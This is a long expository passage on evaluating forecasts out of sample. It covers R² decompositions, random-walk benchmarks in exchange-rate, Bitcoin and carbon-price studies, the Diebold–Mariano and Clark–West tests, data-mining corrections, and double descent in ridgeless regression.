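Ridge multiplies all the OLS forecasts in this example by the same number, so it leaves alignment at 0.046 and improves on OLS only by making the forecasts smaller. Better alignment would require more data, better predictors or a penalty that shrinks useless coefficients more than useful ones. With 1,200 months of data, OLS alignment rises to 0.10. When predictors are correlated, ridge can also change alignment, because it shrinks some combinations of predictors more than others.

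The instability term measures only some of the instability that matters. If we could fit OLS to many independent 120-month histories instead of one, the average forecast would use the true coefficients, a and g would both be 0.14, and u would be 0.163. The average score would still be −14.4%, but the loss would appear in the identity as instability instead of size. Averaging neural networks trained on one history with different seeds removes the effect of the seeds, but not the effect of the noise in that history, which all the networks share.

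The identity also explains why squared correlation is a misleading substitute for R². The two are equal in-sample for an OLS regression with an intercept. *Designing for Prediction* (2026), which derives formulas for the expected out-of-sample performance of OLS and ridge, shows that this equality fails out of sample. In the running example, the squared alignment of the OLS forecasts is 0.2%, but the forecasts would achieve that R² only if they were first scaled down by nearly 90%. Reporting the squared alignment as R² would therefore show a small gain over the benchmark when the forecasts actually perform much worse than it.

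The identity extends to any benchmark if we subtract the benchmark forecast from both the outcome and the model's forecast. With the random walk as the benchmark, the alignment a measures whether the model's predicted changes match the actual changes. The inflation model predicted a fall every month, while inflation rose in five months out of six. Its alignment was −0.77, so shrinking its predicted changes would have reduced the loss but could not have produced a gain.

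### Why a high R² in levels says little

The last value of a persistent series already contains most of what anyone can know about the next one. Suppose a series returns to its mean, and each month's value has a correlation of ρ with the previous month's. The best forecast based on past values then has an R² of ρ² against the mean. The random walk's expected squared error is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of the series, and the best forecast's is (1 − ρ²) times it. Dividing one by the other gives

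best possible R² against the random walk = (1 − ρ)/2

| Monthly correlation, ρ | Best R² against the mean | Best R² against the random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81% | 5% |
| 0.96 | 92% | 2% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 0.5% |

These figures assume that the forecaster knows ρ and the mean. By the earlier approximation pσ²/T, estimating a slope and an intercept from 120 months adds about 1.7% to the squared error. At a correlation of 0.99, this exceeds the 0.5% gain available from using the correct model. Although the random walk is misspecified, it then forecasts better than an estimated version of the correct model, because the very strong restriction it imposes is nearly true.

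The price of Bitcoin is an extreme case. In *Bitcoin's Power Law*, Baquero and Menezes (2026) regress the log of the daily price on the log of the time since Bitcoin began, using data from 2010 to 2026, and find an in-sample R² of 0.96. The price rose by about six orders of magnitude over that period, so the regression can explain 96% of the variation and still have a typical error of a factor of two. In tests from 11 yearly starting dates, a forecast of no change was the most accurate one to three months ahead. A sum of three S-shaped waves had fitted the past best but was among the least accurate models at long horizons.

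The simple power law did win at 12 to 24 months, so a trend can help at horizons long enough for it to outweigh the noise. However, 11 overlapping forecasts of one asset whose price mostly rose are weak evidence. Baquero and Menezes also cite a 2024 study by Shelton that used the logarithm of time to predict Bitcoin's returns instead of its price. The R² was 0.2% in-sample and −7.0% out-of-sample.

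### Exchange rates and the random walk

The best-known case of economic models failing to forecast better than a random walk is in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983). Meese and Rogoff tested three leading models of the dollar's exchange rate against the mark, the pound, the yen and a trade-weighted average. The models explained exchange rates by differences between countries in money supply, income, interest rates and expected inflation, and one also included trade balances. The data began in March 1973 and the forecasts in November 1976, with horizons of 1 to 12 months. Meese and Rogoff called their method "rolling regressions", but they added each new month without dropping old ones, so the window expanded.

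Such a model needs next year's money supplies and interest rates to forecast the exchange rate a year ahead. Meese and Rogoff supplied the actual future values, which no forecaster would have had. If the models had failed only because their predictors were hard to forecast, they should have beaten the random walk with these values. In the main comparison, none had a lower root mean squared error than the random walk at any horizon. The table gives the random walk's root mean squared error for the dollar-mark rate, in approximate percentages, and each model's R² against the random walk, calculated from the published errors. The versions of the models in the table use price levels in place of money supplies and incomes.

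| Horizon | Random walk's error | R², flexible-price model | R², sticky-price model | R², sticky-price model with trade balances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.17 | −9% | −42% | −35% |
| 6 months | 8.71 | −26% | −68% | −46% |
| 12 months | 12.98 | −38% | −69% | −82% |

Some of the many variants that Meese and Rogoff tried beat the random walk for one currency or horizon, but rarely for others. The random walk also forecast poorly, with an error of 18.3% for the dollar-yen rate at 12 months.

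Meese and Rogoff noted that exchange rates probably do not follow a random walk exactly, but that an estimated model may still forecast worse than a random walk because of sampling error. They added that an approximately correct restriction tends to improve accuracy, and suggested that Litterman's shrinkage method might help their unpenalised vector autoregression. For the economic models, their companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models*, took the coefficients from economic theory and earlier research instead of estimating them freely. Removing estimation error in this way cannot help much if the relations themselves are wrong or unstable. The models still forecast worse than the random walk at horizons under 12 months, so Meese and Rogoff concluded that sampling error was not the main reason for their poor performance.

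Thirty years later, Rossi (2013), in *Exchange Rate Predictability*, reviewed the research and retested the main predictors. Rossi found that whether exchange rates are predictable depends on the predictor, the horizon, the period, the model and the method of evaluation. Linear models with few estimated parameters succeeded most often. The most promising predictors were countries' net foreign assets and the variables in a Taylor rule, which describes how central banks set interest rates in response to inflation and economic activity. Many predictors worked in-sample, but only the Taylor-rule variables gave consistently significant forecasts at short horizons. No predictor worked for all countries and periods, and the random walk without drift was the hardest benchmark to beat.

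*Exchange rate predictability* (Jackson and Magkonis, 2024), a later survey of 8,413 published forecast results, also found that simpler models did better but, unlike the earlier survey, found no clear advantage for Taylor-rule models. The average ratio of the model's root mean squared error to the random walk's was 1.042, which corresponds to an R² of about −9%. Non-linear models had ratios about 5% higher than linear ones, other things equal. Models that pooled several countries, and so had more data for each coefficient, had ratios about 3% lower. Models based on purchasing power parity, the idea that exchange rates offset differences in price levels, had ratios about 7% lower than models based on money supplies. Since researchers are more likely to publish successes, the true average may be higher than 1.042.

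Machine learning has not clearly changed this result. In *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle*, Agyekum, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) forecast the monthly exchange rate between the US and Canadian dollars, using predictors built from past rates and the calendar month. They refitted each model on an expanding window and tested it on the 18 months from December 2024 to May 2026. The R² figures below are calculated from their root mean squared errors.

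| Model | Root mean squared error | R² against the random walk |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.0158 | 0% |
| Linear regression | 0.0197 | −55% |
| Random forest | 0.0202 | −63% |
| AdaBoost | 0.0225 | −103% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.0228 | −108% |
| XGBoost | 0.0235 | −121% |

Agyekum and colleagues nevertheless report that linear regression significantly outperformed the random walk. They base this conclusion on a significance test of the same squared errors, and it cannot be right if the errors in the table are correct. The regression also has larger average absolute and percentage errors than the random walk, so the test most likely has a reversed sign.

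They also class every model as highly accurate because its average error is below 10% of the exchange rate. That standard is far too easy, since a constant forecast of 1.328, the full-sample average, would have been within 10% in every month since 2017. Their version of Theil's U has the same weakness because it divides by the level of the exchange rate. It is only 0.014 for linear regression, even though that model's error is 1.25 times the random walk's.

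Agyekum and colleagues forecast monthly averages of daily rates, which should have given the models a small advantage. As Meese and Rogoff pointed out, averaging a random walk makes successive changes positively correlated. With many days in each month, the correlation is about 0.25, enough to reduce the squared error by about 6% even if daily changes are completely unpredictable. None of the models achieved this reduction in the 18 test months, though that period is too short to rank them reliably. The study did not include ridge or the lasso, so it cannot show whether a penalty would have improved the linear regression.

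### Carbon prices at five horizons

In *Do Carbon Price Forecasts Improve Compliance Procurement?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare penalised regressions with a random walk. They forecast the price of European Union emission allowances one to five trading days ahead, using energy prices, financial data and other predictors available at the time. They chose each model's settings on earlier data and tested the model from 169 forecast origins between May and December 2025. The table gives R² relative to the random walk.

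| Model | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic regression | −10.8% | 1.7% | −1,422% | −4,557% | −7,722% |
| Elastic net | 0.0% | 0.7% | −9.5% | −366% | −1,490% |
| Lasso | 0.0% | −0.2% | 3.9% | −58% | −764% |
| Chen and colleagues' own forecast | 1.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% | 9.3% | 15.5% |

At five days, the lasso has an R² of 89% against the dynamic regression and −764% against the random walk. The penalty greatly reduced the error, but the random walk was still far more accurate, so the lasso forecasts were not useful. The dynamic regression is only a rough substitute for OLS, because it has a tuning setting that may act as a light penalty. The regression's error also more than quadruples between two and three days, which is hard to explain by the extra day alone. Its five-day forecasts were €12 too high on average, so it may have extrapolated badly from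 unusual predictor values, or the calculation may contain a mistake.

At the one-day horizon, the lasso and elastic net matched the random walk's accuracy because they nearly reproduced its forecast. The lasso put almost all its weight on the current price, while the elastic net split the weight between the current price and the previous day's.

Chen and colleagues make their own forecasts with a transformer, a type of neural network, and use a second network to correct its errors at five days. Before adjustment, the squared error of the one-day forecasts was 17% higher than the random walk's. They then used the earlier data to correct the average level and scale of the forecasts, which made the error slightly lower than the random walk's, as the table shows.

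Measured against the average price in the test period, the one-day forecast has an R² of 95.8%, and the random walk, which predicts the last value, has an R² of about 95.7%. By the fifth day, the forecast's R² against the average price has fallen to 87.7%, while its R² against the random walk has risen from 1.2% to 15.5%. The price becomes harder to predict as the horizon grows, but the model's advantage over the random walk increases.

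Much of that advantage came from the rise in allowance prices during the test. Because prices rose, the random walk's five-day forecasts were €0.67 too low on average, compared with €0.28 for Chen and colleagues' forecast. This smaller average error accounts for about 70% of the reduction in squared error at five days. Adding €0.67 to every random-walk forecast would have given an R² of 13%, although nobody could have known the right amount in advance. The test lasted only eight months and prices mostly rose, so it cannot show whether the model would do as well when prices fall.

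## Testing whether a forecast gain is real

A model can beat its benchmark by luck, even over ten years of monthly forecasts. To judge how likely that is, researchers compare the reduction in squared error with what chance could produce. The usual test works well for two unrelated forecasts but is less suitable when one model extends the other, as any regression does when the benchmark is zero or the historical mean.

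### The Diebold–Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano (1994), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, proposed testing the average difference between two forecasts' losses. With squared error as the loss, e₁ as the benchmark's forecast error and e₂ as the model's, the steps are:

1. For each of the P forecasts, subtract the model's squared error from the benchmark's: dₜ = e₁ₜ² − e₂ₜ².
2. Average these differences. The result, d̄, is the benchmark's MSPE minus the model's, so a positive value favours the model.
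3. Estimate the long-run variance of the differences, S = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁), where γₖ is the covariance between differences k periods apart and h is the forecast horizon.
4. Calculate DM = d̄/√(S/P).

If the two forecasts are equally accurate on average and the test period is long, the DM statistic is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance 1. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, a value above 1.645 is evidence of a gain. A two-sided test at the same level requires a value above 1.96 or below −1.96.

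The covariances in step 3 matter when forecasts are made more than one period ahead, because the forecast periods then overlap. If 12-month forecasts are made every month, and the correlation between their loss differences falls evenly from 1 to 0 as the gap between forecasts grows from 0 to 12 months, S is 12 times γ₀. Ignoring the covariances would then make the DM statistic about 3.5 times as large as it should be.

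In a small sample the sum in step 3 can be negative. Many researchers, including Agyekum and Obese, therefore use a Newey–West estimate, which gives less weight to longer lags. With the usual weights, an estimate that stops at lag h − 1 is only two-thirds of S in the 12-month example, which makes the statistic about 22% too large.

A further correction, which David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold published in 1997, multiplies DM by

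√[(P + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/P)/P]

*Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) applies this correction to forecasts of Canadian unemployment and inflation, and compares the corrected statistic with a t distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom. The correction lowers the statistic by 6% for Agyekum and Obese's 204 forecasts made 12 months ahead. With only 24 such forecasts, it would almost halve the statistic.

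The test can compare two penalised models, though the more accurate one can differ between markets. *A Comparison of High-Dimensional Variable Selection Procedures for Electricity Spot Price Forecasting* (2026) finds that the elastic net was significantly more accurate than the lasso in Spain and in the joint German–Luxembourg market, but significantly less accurate in one Swedish price area.

Two forecasts may differ in accuracy even when a test finds no significant difference between them. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) uses 966 trading days to compare averaged neural-network forecasts of the S&P 500 with a forecast of no change. The networks' errors were slightly larger, but not significantly so. The paper concludes that the test period was too short to show any meaningful difference.

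### Why nested models distort the test

In the running example, the OLS regression nests the zero forecast, because setting all 20 coefficients to zero produces that forecast. If the 20 predictors were useless, the true coefficients would all be zero, and a regression using them would forecast exactly as well as the benchmark. But the forecaster has to estimate the coefficients, and the estimation errors add 0.167 to the MSPE. The average loss difference is then −0.167 instead of zero. With 120 forecasts, DM averages about −2.1, so it is very unlikely to reach +1.645.

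In a longer test, the average DM falls further below zero. It is about −4.3 over 480 forecasts, because the standard error falls while the estimation noise in each forecast stays the same. A penalty brings the average closer to zero. With useless predictors and a penalty of 8.3, ridge has an average DM of only −0.2 over 120 forecasts, because the penalty removes most of the noise.

The normal approximation can also fail. Pitarakis (2023), in *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments*, explains that if the larger model's extra predictors are useless, the two models' forecasts become identical as the training sample grows. The loss differences and their variance both shrink to zero, so their ratio need not follow a normal distribution. Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, describe how the correct distribution depends on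 the number of extra predictors, the ratio of test data to training data and whether the window rolls or expands. Pitarakis instead averages the two models' squared errors over slightly different parts of the test period, which keeps the variance of the difference above zero even if the forecasts coincide, so normal critical values apply.

### The Clark–West adjustment

Most applied researchers use a simpler remedy from Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*. Let ŷ₁ be the smaller model's forecast and ŷ₂ the larger model's. The larger model's error is e₂ = e₁ − (ŷ₂ − ŷ₁). Squaring this and rearranging gives

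e₁² − e₂² = 2e₁(ŷ₂ − ŷ₁) − (ŷ₂ − ŷ₁)²

If the extra predictors are useless, the smaller model's error is unrelated to the gap between the forecasts, so the first term averages about zero. The second term is negative whenever the forecasts differ. Clark and West add it back:

f = e₁² − e₂² + (ŷ₂ − ŷ₁)² = 2e₁(ŷ₂ − ŷ₁)

They then divide the average of f by its standard error and report predictability at the 10% level if the result exceeds 1.282, or at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.645.

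Clark and West checked the procedure in 48 sets of 5,000 simulations, some resembling monthly stock returns and others quarterly economic growth. The size of a test is the share of samples in which it signals predictability when there is none, and it should equal the chosen significance level.

| | Adjusted | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Median size, 10% level | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Median size, 5% level | 4.1% | 0.3% |
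| Detection rate with real predictability, 10% level | 19.0% | 3.1% |

At the 10% level, the adjusted test's size was between 5% and 10% in all 48 sets. The last row comes from simulated stock returns, with 120 months of initial training data and 360 forecasts. Clark and West give the predictor's R² in that design as about 5%, but the parameters they list imply about 0.2%. The lower figure is close to Guo and Wachter's estimate for published predictors, and it explains why even the adjusted test usually failed to detect a real relation.

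The adjustment is simplest when the benchmark is a forecast of zero, the case Clark and West (2005) examined earlier in *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference*. Then f is 2yŷ₂, twice the outcome times the larger model's forecast. If nothing in the past helps predict y, this product averages zero no matter how the forecaster produced ŷ₂.

### Useful predictors, useless forecasts

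With the running example's real signal of 0.02, OLS has an MSPE of 1.167 and the zero forecast 1.020. The difference is −0.147. The squared gap between the two forecasts is simply the squared OLS forecast, which averages 0.187. Adding it back gives

−0.147 + 0.187 = +0.040

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The adjusted difference is positive because the predictors contain information about the target. The unadjusted difference is negative because OLS coefficients estimated from 120 months are too imprecise for the forecast to benefit from that information, so a forecaster choosing between the two should use the zero forecast.

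The adjusted difference overstates the available gain. It is twice the 0.02 that a forecaster would gain by knowing the true coefficients, because the adjustment adds back the signal in the OLS forecasts as well as the noise.

If ridge multiplies every coefficient by the same factor at every date, it also multiplies each f by that factor. The average of f and its standard error scale together, so the Clark–West statistic is the same for every finite penalty. A significant value therefore cannot show that the penalty was well chosen or that the penalised forecast is more accurate than the benchmark.

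The same divergence appears in Clark and West's forecasts of US economic growth from 1985 to 2004. One model used only last quarter's growth, and the other also used four lags of an index of economic activity. With rolling windows of 67 quarters, the smaller model had an MSPE of 3.89 and the larger one 3.93. The adjustment was about 1, a quarter of the larger model's MSPE, and raised the test statistic to 2.07. The index evidently helped to predict growth, but adding it did not make the forecasts more accurate.

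For monthly stock returns from 1964 to 2004, a rolling regression on the dividend-price ratio had a larger forecast error than the historical mean (19.57 against 18.92). The adjusted statistic was only 0.04, so that test gave no evidence that the ratio contained any information about future returns.

### Testing the method as estimated

To judge which forecasts will be more accurate, a forecaster needs a null hypothesis (the claim under test) that includes estimation error. *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2006) provides one for comparing forecasting methods, where a method consists of the model, the estimator and the training window. A ridge regression with cross-validated λ trained on 120 months is therefore a different method from the same regression trained on 60 months.

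In its simplest form, their test uses the DM statistic with normal critical values, but its null hypothesis is that the two methods as estimated have the same expected loss. Clark and McCracken (2012), in *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons*, give an example of equal expected loss. A forecast of zero and an average of the last T outcomes are equally accurate when the squared true mean equals σ²/T. With Nau's figures for the S&P 500, an average monthly change of 0.57% and a standard deviation of 4.2%, this happens when T is 54 months. With less data, zero is the better forecast even though the true mean is positive.

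In the running example, OLS would be as accurate as the zero forecast if the squared coefficients summed to 0.167. They sum to only 0.02, so the zero forecast is more accurate and the Giacomini–White hypothesis of equal accuracy is false. In a two-sided test, the expected statistic would take about 12 years of forecasts to reach −1.96.

The theory requires a rolling window of fixed length and many more test observations than the window contains. It does not cover expanding windows, because estimation error shrinks as the data accumulate. Clark and McCracken developed an alternative that allows expanding windows. They simulate data in which the extra coefficients are just large enough for the two models to forecast equally well, then compare the test statistic from the real data with those from the simulated data. Their theory covers only linear models estimated by OLS.

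Giacomini and White also test whether a forecaster could have known in advance which method would do better at each date, for example from the latest loss difference or the state of the business cycle. If so, the forecaster can switch between methods. In their working paper, Giacomini and White (2003) show that under squared error the null hypothesis of this conditional test holds only if the two forecasts are identical or the true expected outcome lies exactly halfway between them. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* argues that this condition cannot hold at every date when forecasters estimate their models on rolling windows. The simple version of the test avoids this problem because it requires the losses to be equal only on average.

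### What the tests establish for penalised models

Clark and West derived their results for least-squares regressions, so the critical values may not apply to ridge or the lasso. With a zero benchmark, the adjusted difference equals 2yŷ₂, which still has mean zero under the null hypothesis. But the normal approximation may be poor for a lasso that drops every predictor in most windows, because only the few months with a non-zero forecast then provide any evidence.

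The Giacomini–White approach is the most natural for a penalised model. It permits almost any estimator with a limited memory, including Bayesian ones, and treats the choice of λ as part of the method if the forecaster chooses it within each window. In their 2003 paper, Giacomini and White used it to compare ways of forecasting eight US series from 146 candidate variables. Bayesian shrinkage was preferred for measures of real activity such as output. For price indexes, none of the methods was distinguishable from a regression on the index's own past.

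A third approach is to estimate how accurate the model would be if its coefficients were known. Escanciano and Parra (2024), in *Extending the Scope of Inference About Predictive Ability to Machine Learning Methods*, examine when the test-period MSPE, plus or minus two standard errors, gives a valid range for this accuracy. They require training and testing to use the same loss function, such as squared error. They also require the estimates to approach the true coefficients quickly, which for the lasso means that only a few predictors matter.

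The second condition can fail when many predictors each have a small effect. The test-period MSPE then includes estimation error that the standard error does not reflect. A longer test period narrows the range but does not remove this error, so Escanciano and Parra recommend a test period that is short relative to the training period.

They regard exchange rates as a case with many small effects, and for such cases they propose a different statistic based on the covariance between outcomes and machine-learning forecasts. It is normally distributed in large samples if returns are unpredictable. Like the Clark–West statistic against zero, it can reveal predictability without showing that the forecasts have a smaller squared error.

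### How many forecasts a small gain requires

The best ridge forecast in the running example lowers the MSPE by 0.0021, or 0.2%. The monthly loss difference has a standard deviation of about 0.093, more than 40 times as large. For the expected DM statistic to reach 1.645, the number of forecasts must be

P = (1.645 × 0.093/0.0021)² ≈ 5,000

The table gives the corresponding figures for other forecasts, calculated before rounding. These figures ignore the correlation between loss differences that overlapping training windows create. Accounting for it would raise the requirements for the estimated models by about a tenth.

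| Forecast | Reduction in MSPE against zero | Forecasts needed, DM | Adjusted difference | Forecasts needed, Clark–West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | −0.147 | no number suffices | 0.040 | 1,290 |
| Ridge keeping half | −0.027 | no number suffices | 0.020 | 1,290 |
| Best ridge | 0.002 | 5,150 | 0.004 | 1,290 |
| True coefficients | 0.020 | 550 | 0.040 | 140 |

Even after 5,000 months, or more than 400 years, the statistic would fall below 1.645 in about half of all samples. Detecting the gain four times out of five would take nearly 12,000 months. Someone who knew the true coefficients would still need 46 years of forecasts to reach an expected DM of 1.645. Detecting the information in the predictors takes less time than detecting the ridge gain, but still more than a century.

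With ten years of forecasts, the expected DM for the best ridge model is 0.25. A two-sided 5% test would give a significant result in about 6% of samples, and about a quarter of those results would favour the zero forecast. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) calls a significant result in the wrong direction a type III error. When a test has so little power (chance of detecting a real difference), even a significant result is weak evidence about which forecast is better.

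Stronger signals are far easier to confirm. If the squared coefficients summed to 0.2 instead of 0.02, confirming the gain from the best ridge forecast would take only about 115 months. This is one reason tests on electricity prices can distinguish between two penalties, while tests on stock returns often cannot distinguish a model from the historical mean.

### The case for in-sample tests

Setting aside half the data for forecasting may be wasteful if the aim is to test whether predictors contain information. Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, argue that in-sample tests are as reliable as out-of-sample tests if the researcher uses correct critical values. Adding useless predictors always raises R², but the F-test, the standard test that a group of coefficients is zero, already allows for that. They are concerned with testing whether a relation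 exists, and accept that a misspecified model may forecast better.

They also reject the idea that out-of-sample tests prevent data mining, because researchers can search over those results too. The remedy for both in-sample and out-of-sample tests is a critical value that accounts for the search.

Inoue and Kilian find that in-sample tests are often more powerful than out-of-sample tests because they use all the data. Suppose a single predictor carries the running example's whole signal, and 240 months are available. A one-sided t-test on all 240 months detects the relation at the 5% level about 71% of the time. Training on 120-month windows and applying the Clark–West test to the last 120 months detects it less than half the time. A predictor that is significant in-sample but insignificant out-of-sample may therefore be genuine.

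Hansen and Timmermann, in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, show where the power goes. Let W be a standard in-sample statistic for testing whether the p extra coefficients are zero. For one-step forecasts from an expanding window, with constant noise variance, the sum of the loss differences divided by that variance is approximately

W on all the data − W on the initial training data + p × ln(initial share of the data)

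The comparison therefore subtracts the evidence in the initial training data. In the running example, with 20 predictors and forecasts starting halfway through 240 months, the expected values are 24.8 − 22.4 − 13.9 = −11.5, where the last term is the accumulated estimation noise. A researcher who only wants to test whether the coefficients are zero could avoid both deductions by using W on all the data.

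Inoue and Kilian's argument depends on using the right critical values, which are hard to obtain for a persistent predictor with Stambaugh bias or after an unrecorded search. Their theory assumes stationary predictors and noise with constant variance, so it is less secure for the dividend-price ratio than for a predictor that changes quickly.

### Diebold's view and the replies

Diebold (2015) reaches a similar conclusion in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*. He points out that he and Mariano designed their test to compare forecasts, such as those from two surveys, without reference to the models behind them. For comparing models, he considers full-sample methods simpler and more compelling, though he allows that it might be harder to produce a false success through data mining out of sample.

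Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, support that last point with simulations in which no predictor has any value. When they searched 25 candidates for the best in-sample model, it passed a nominal 5% test more than 70% of the time. Out of sample, estimation noise puts every model at a disadvantage, so with four predictors per model, they had to search all 4,845 combinations of 20 candidates before the best had a 5% chance of passing.

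This protection comes from the same estimation noise that makes the unadjusted DM test conservative. Hansen and Timmermann accept that the argument is weaker if the researcher uses the Clark–West adjustment, which removes the disadvantage that this noise creates for a large model. The more a test corrects for the noise, the more carefully the researcher has to account for the search that produced the model.

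Another reply to Diebold is that relations change. Clark and McCracken consider this the strongest argument for out-of-sample tests, because a sequence of forecasts can show when a relation stopped holding, while a full-sample coefficient averages over good and bad periods. There is also a practical reply. Hansen and Timmermann note that someone choosing a forecasting method needs to know how it would have performed with the data available at the time, which a significant coefficient does not show.

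The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the two tests suit different questions. A full-sample test is usually better for checking whether a stable relation exists. An out-of-sample comparison is needed to judge a method together with its estimation error, penalty and window, although detecting a small gain may take centuries of data.

### Searching over windows, models and periods

A researcher can make a weak result look significant by trying several ways of dividing the data. Hansen and Timmermann report that choosing the most favourable starting date for the test can raise the rejection rate of a nominal 5% test above 20%. A researcher can also search for the most favourable training window. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, evaluate forecasts over a wide range of window lengths and base the test on all the results.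 This also helps honest researchers, who may miss real predictability if they use only one window.

The significance threshold must also account for the number of models tested. If a researcher tests 20 models against a benchmark and the results are independent, the largest statistic has to exceed about 2.8 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 1.645 for a single model. In practice the results are correlated because the models share data and often predictors, so the right threshold is lower and depends on how strong the correlation is.

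Halbert White's "reality check", published in 2000, estimates how large the best model's average gain could be by luck alone. The researcher shifts each model's loss differences so that its average gain is zero, then resamples blocks of dates, keeping all the models' differences for each date together. The best average gain is recorded in each resample. If the actual best gain exceeds 95% of these, it is significant at the 5% level. Peter Hansen's 2005 version scales each gain by its standard error and limits the influence of very poor models, which can make a good one harder to detect. Clark and McCracken warn that both methods rest on theory for non-nested models, so neither directly applies when every candidate contains the benchmark.

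A model confidence set compares forecasting models without a benchmark. The researcher starts with all the candidates and tests whether they are equally accurate. If the test rejects this, the researcher drops the worst model and repeats the test on the rest, until it no longer rejects. The remaining set should contain the best model at a chosen level of confidence. With a weak signal, the set may include OLS, ridge, the lasso and the historical mean, because the data cannot establish which is most accurate.

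These calculations have to include every model the researcher tried, even the discarded ones.

An average gain may also come from a single episode, as with the accruals predictor, which owed most of its success to 2000–2002. In a 2010 paper, Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi proposed averaging the loss difference over a stretch of dates that moves through the test period. If each stretch covers 30% of the test period, the largest absolute statistic must exceed about 3.0, instead of 1.96, to be significant at the 5% level, because the researcher has in effect searched for the best or worst stretch. Their earlier test for forecast breakdowns compares a model's out-of-sample losses with its in-sample losses, so it can detect that a model has deteriorated even when its benchmark has deteriorated just as much and their relative accuracy is unchanged.

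## Models with more parameters than observations

In the examples so far, adding predictors without new signal makes OLS forecasts worse, and OLS has no unique solution once predictors outnumber observations. But many machine-learning models have far more parameters than observations, fit their training data exactly and still predict new data well. In *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly (2025) points to language models with more than a trillion parameters and argues that economists' preference for small models is mistaken in finance too.

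### Double descent

When predictors outnumber observations, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data exactly. Ridgeless regression picks the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which is the limit of the ridge solution as the penalty goes to zero.

Suppose there is one training month, the target is 1, and every predictor equals 1 or −1. With one predictor, an exact fit requires a coefficient of 1 or −1. With 100 predictors, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients gives each predictor a coefficient of 0.01 or −0.01, and that sum falls from 1 to 0.01. Both models fit the training month perfectly, but in a new month with unrelated predictor values, the larger model's forecast is typically a tenth as far from zero as the smaller one's.

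T months of data vary in at most T directions. Ridgeless regression fits those directions exactly and gives every other direction a coefficient of zero. As with OLS, each fitted direction adds σ²/(Td) to the variance, where d is the variance of that direction in the training window. If p uncorrelated predictors of unit variance greatly outnumber the months, all their variation in the training window falls in T directions, each with a d close to p/T. In a new month, each of these directions has a variance of only 1, so the small coefficients that produced an exact fit have little effect on the forecast. If p is close to T, some directions hardly vary in the training window, so their d is close to zero and their coefficients can be very large.

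Let γ be the ratio of predictors to observations, p/T. For uncorrelated predictors in large samples, Guo and colleagues give the variance of the ridgeless forecast as

variance = σ²/(γ − 1), for γ above 1

This is 10 times the noise variance at γ = 1.1, equal to it at γ = 2, and a thousandth of it at γ = 1,000.

The exact fit is also biased, because it recovers only the part of the true coefficients that lies in the T observed directions. On average, that part accounts for a share 1/γ of the coefficients' sum of squares, B, so the squared bias is B(1 − 1/γ). The table applies these formulas to the running example, with 120 months and the same total signal of 0.02 spread over an increasing number of predictors. Below γ = 1 the exact fit is impossible, so the first two rows use OLS, whose variance is σ²γ/(1 − γ). Both R² columns use a forecast of zero as the benchmark.

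| Predictors | γ | Squared bias | Variance | R², no penalty | R², best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | −96% | 0.07% |
| 108 | 0.9 | 0 | 9.00 | −880% | 0.04% |
| 132 | 1.1 | 0.002 | 10.00 | −979% | 0.03% |
| 240 | 2 | 0.010 | 1.00 | −97% | 0.02% |
| 1,200 | 10 | 0.018 | 0.11 | −11% | 0.004% |
| 120,000 | 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.001 | −0.1% | below 0.001% |

Out-of-sample error rises to a peak as the number of predictors approaches the number of observations, then falls again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues documented this pattern, called double descent, in 2019. It is consistent with the trade-off between bias and variance, because each predictor added beyond the peak shrinks the coefficients further, so variance falls and bias rises, as they do when a forecaster raises a ridge penalty.

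In this example, the error in the second descent falls only towards that of the zero forecast. By the two formulas above, ridgeless regression beats the zero forecast only if B(1 − 1/γ) is larger than σ², so the signal has to be stronger than the noise. That may be true when recognising photographs, but in monthly stock returns the signal is far weaker than the noise. The error of the best ridge forecast has no peak and is never larger than that of the zero forecast. The ridge penalty, σ²γ/B, rises from 25 in the first row to 50,000 in the last.

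Ridgeless regression can do better when predictors are correlated and the signal lies in the few directions along which they vary most. The model then fits noise in the training data along the many remaining directions, which contribute little to new forecasts. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. Whether it occurs depends on where the signal lies, so it cannot be predicted from the number of parameters alone.

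### Twelve thousand features from 15 predictors

The case for large models in finance is that the extra predictors add new signal, unlike those considered so far. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2022; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024) models returns as depending on the predictors through an unknown function. A forecaster can approximate that function with many transformed predictors, called features, but a small model leaves most of them out. The theory assumes that total predictability is fixed and, on average, spread evenly over the features, and it lets the numbers of features and months grow together.

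Under these assumptions, a strategy that invests in proportion to the forecast earns a higher expected return as the forecaster adds features. Its volatility rises sharply near γ = 1 and then declines, and its Sharpe ratio rises with the number of features. Kelly recommends using as many features as the forecaster can compute, but adds that this does not justify including arbitrary predictors.

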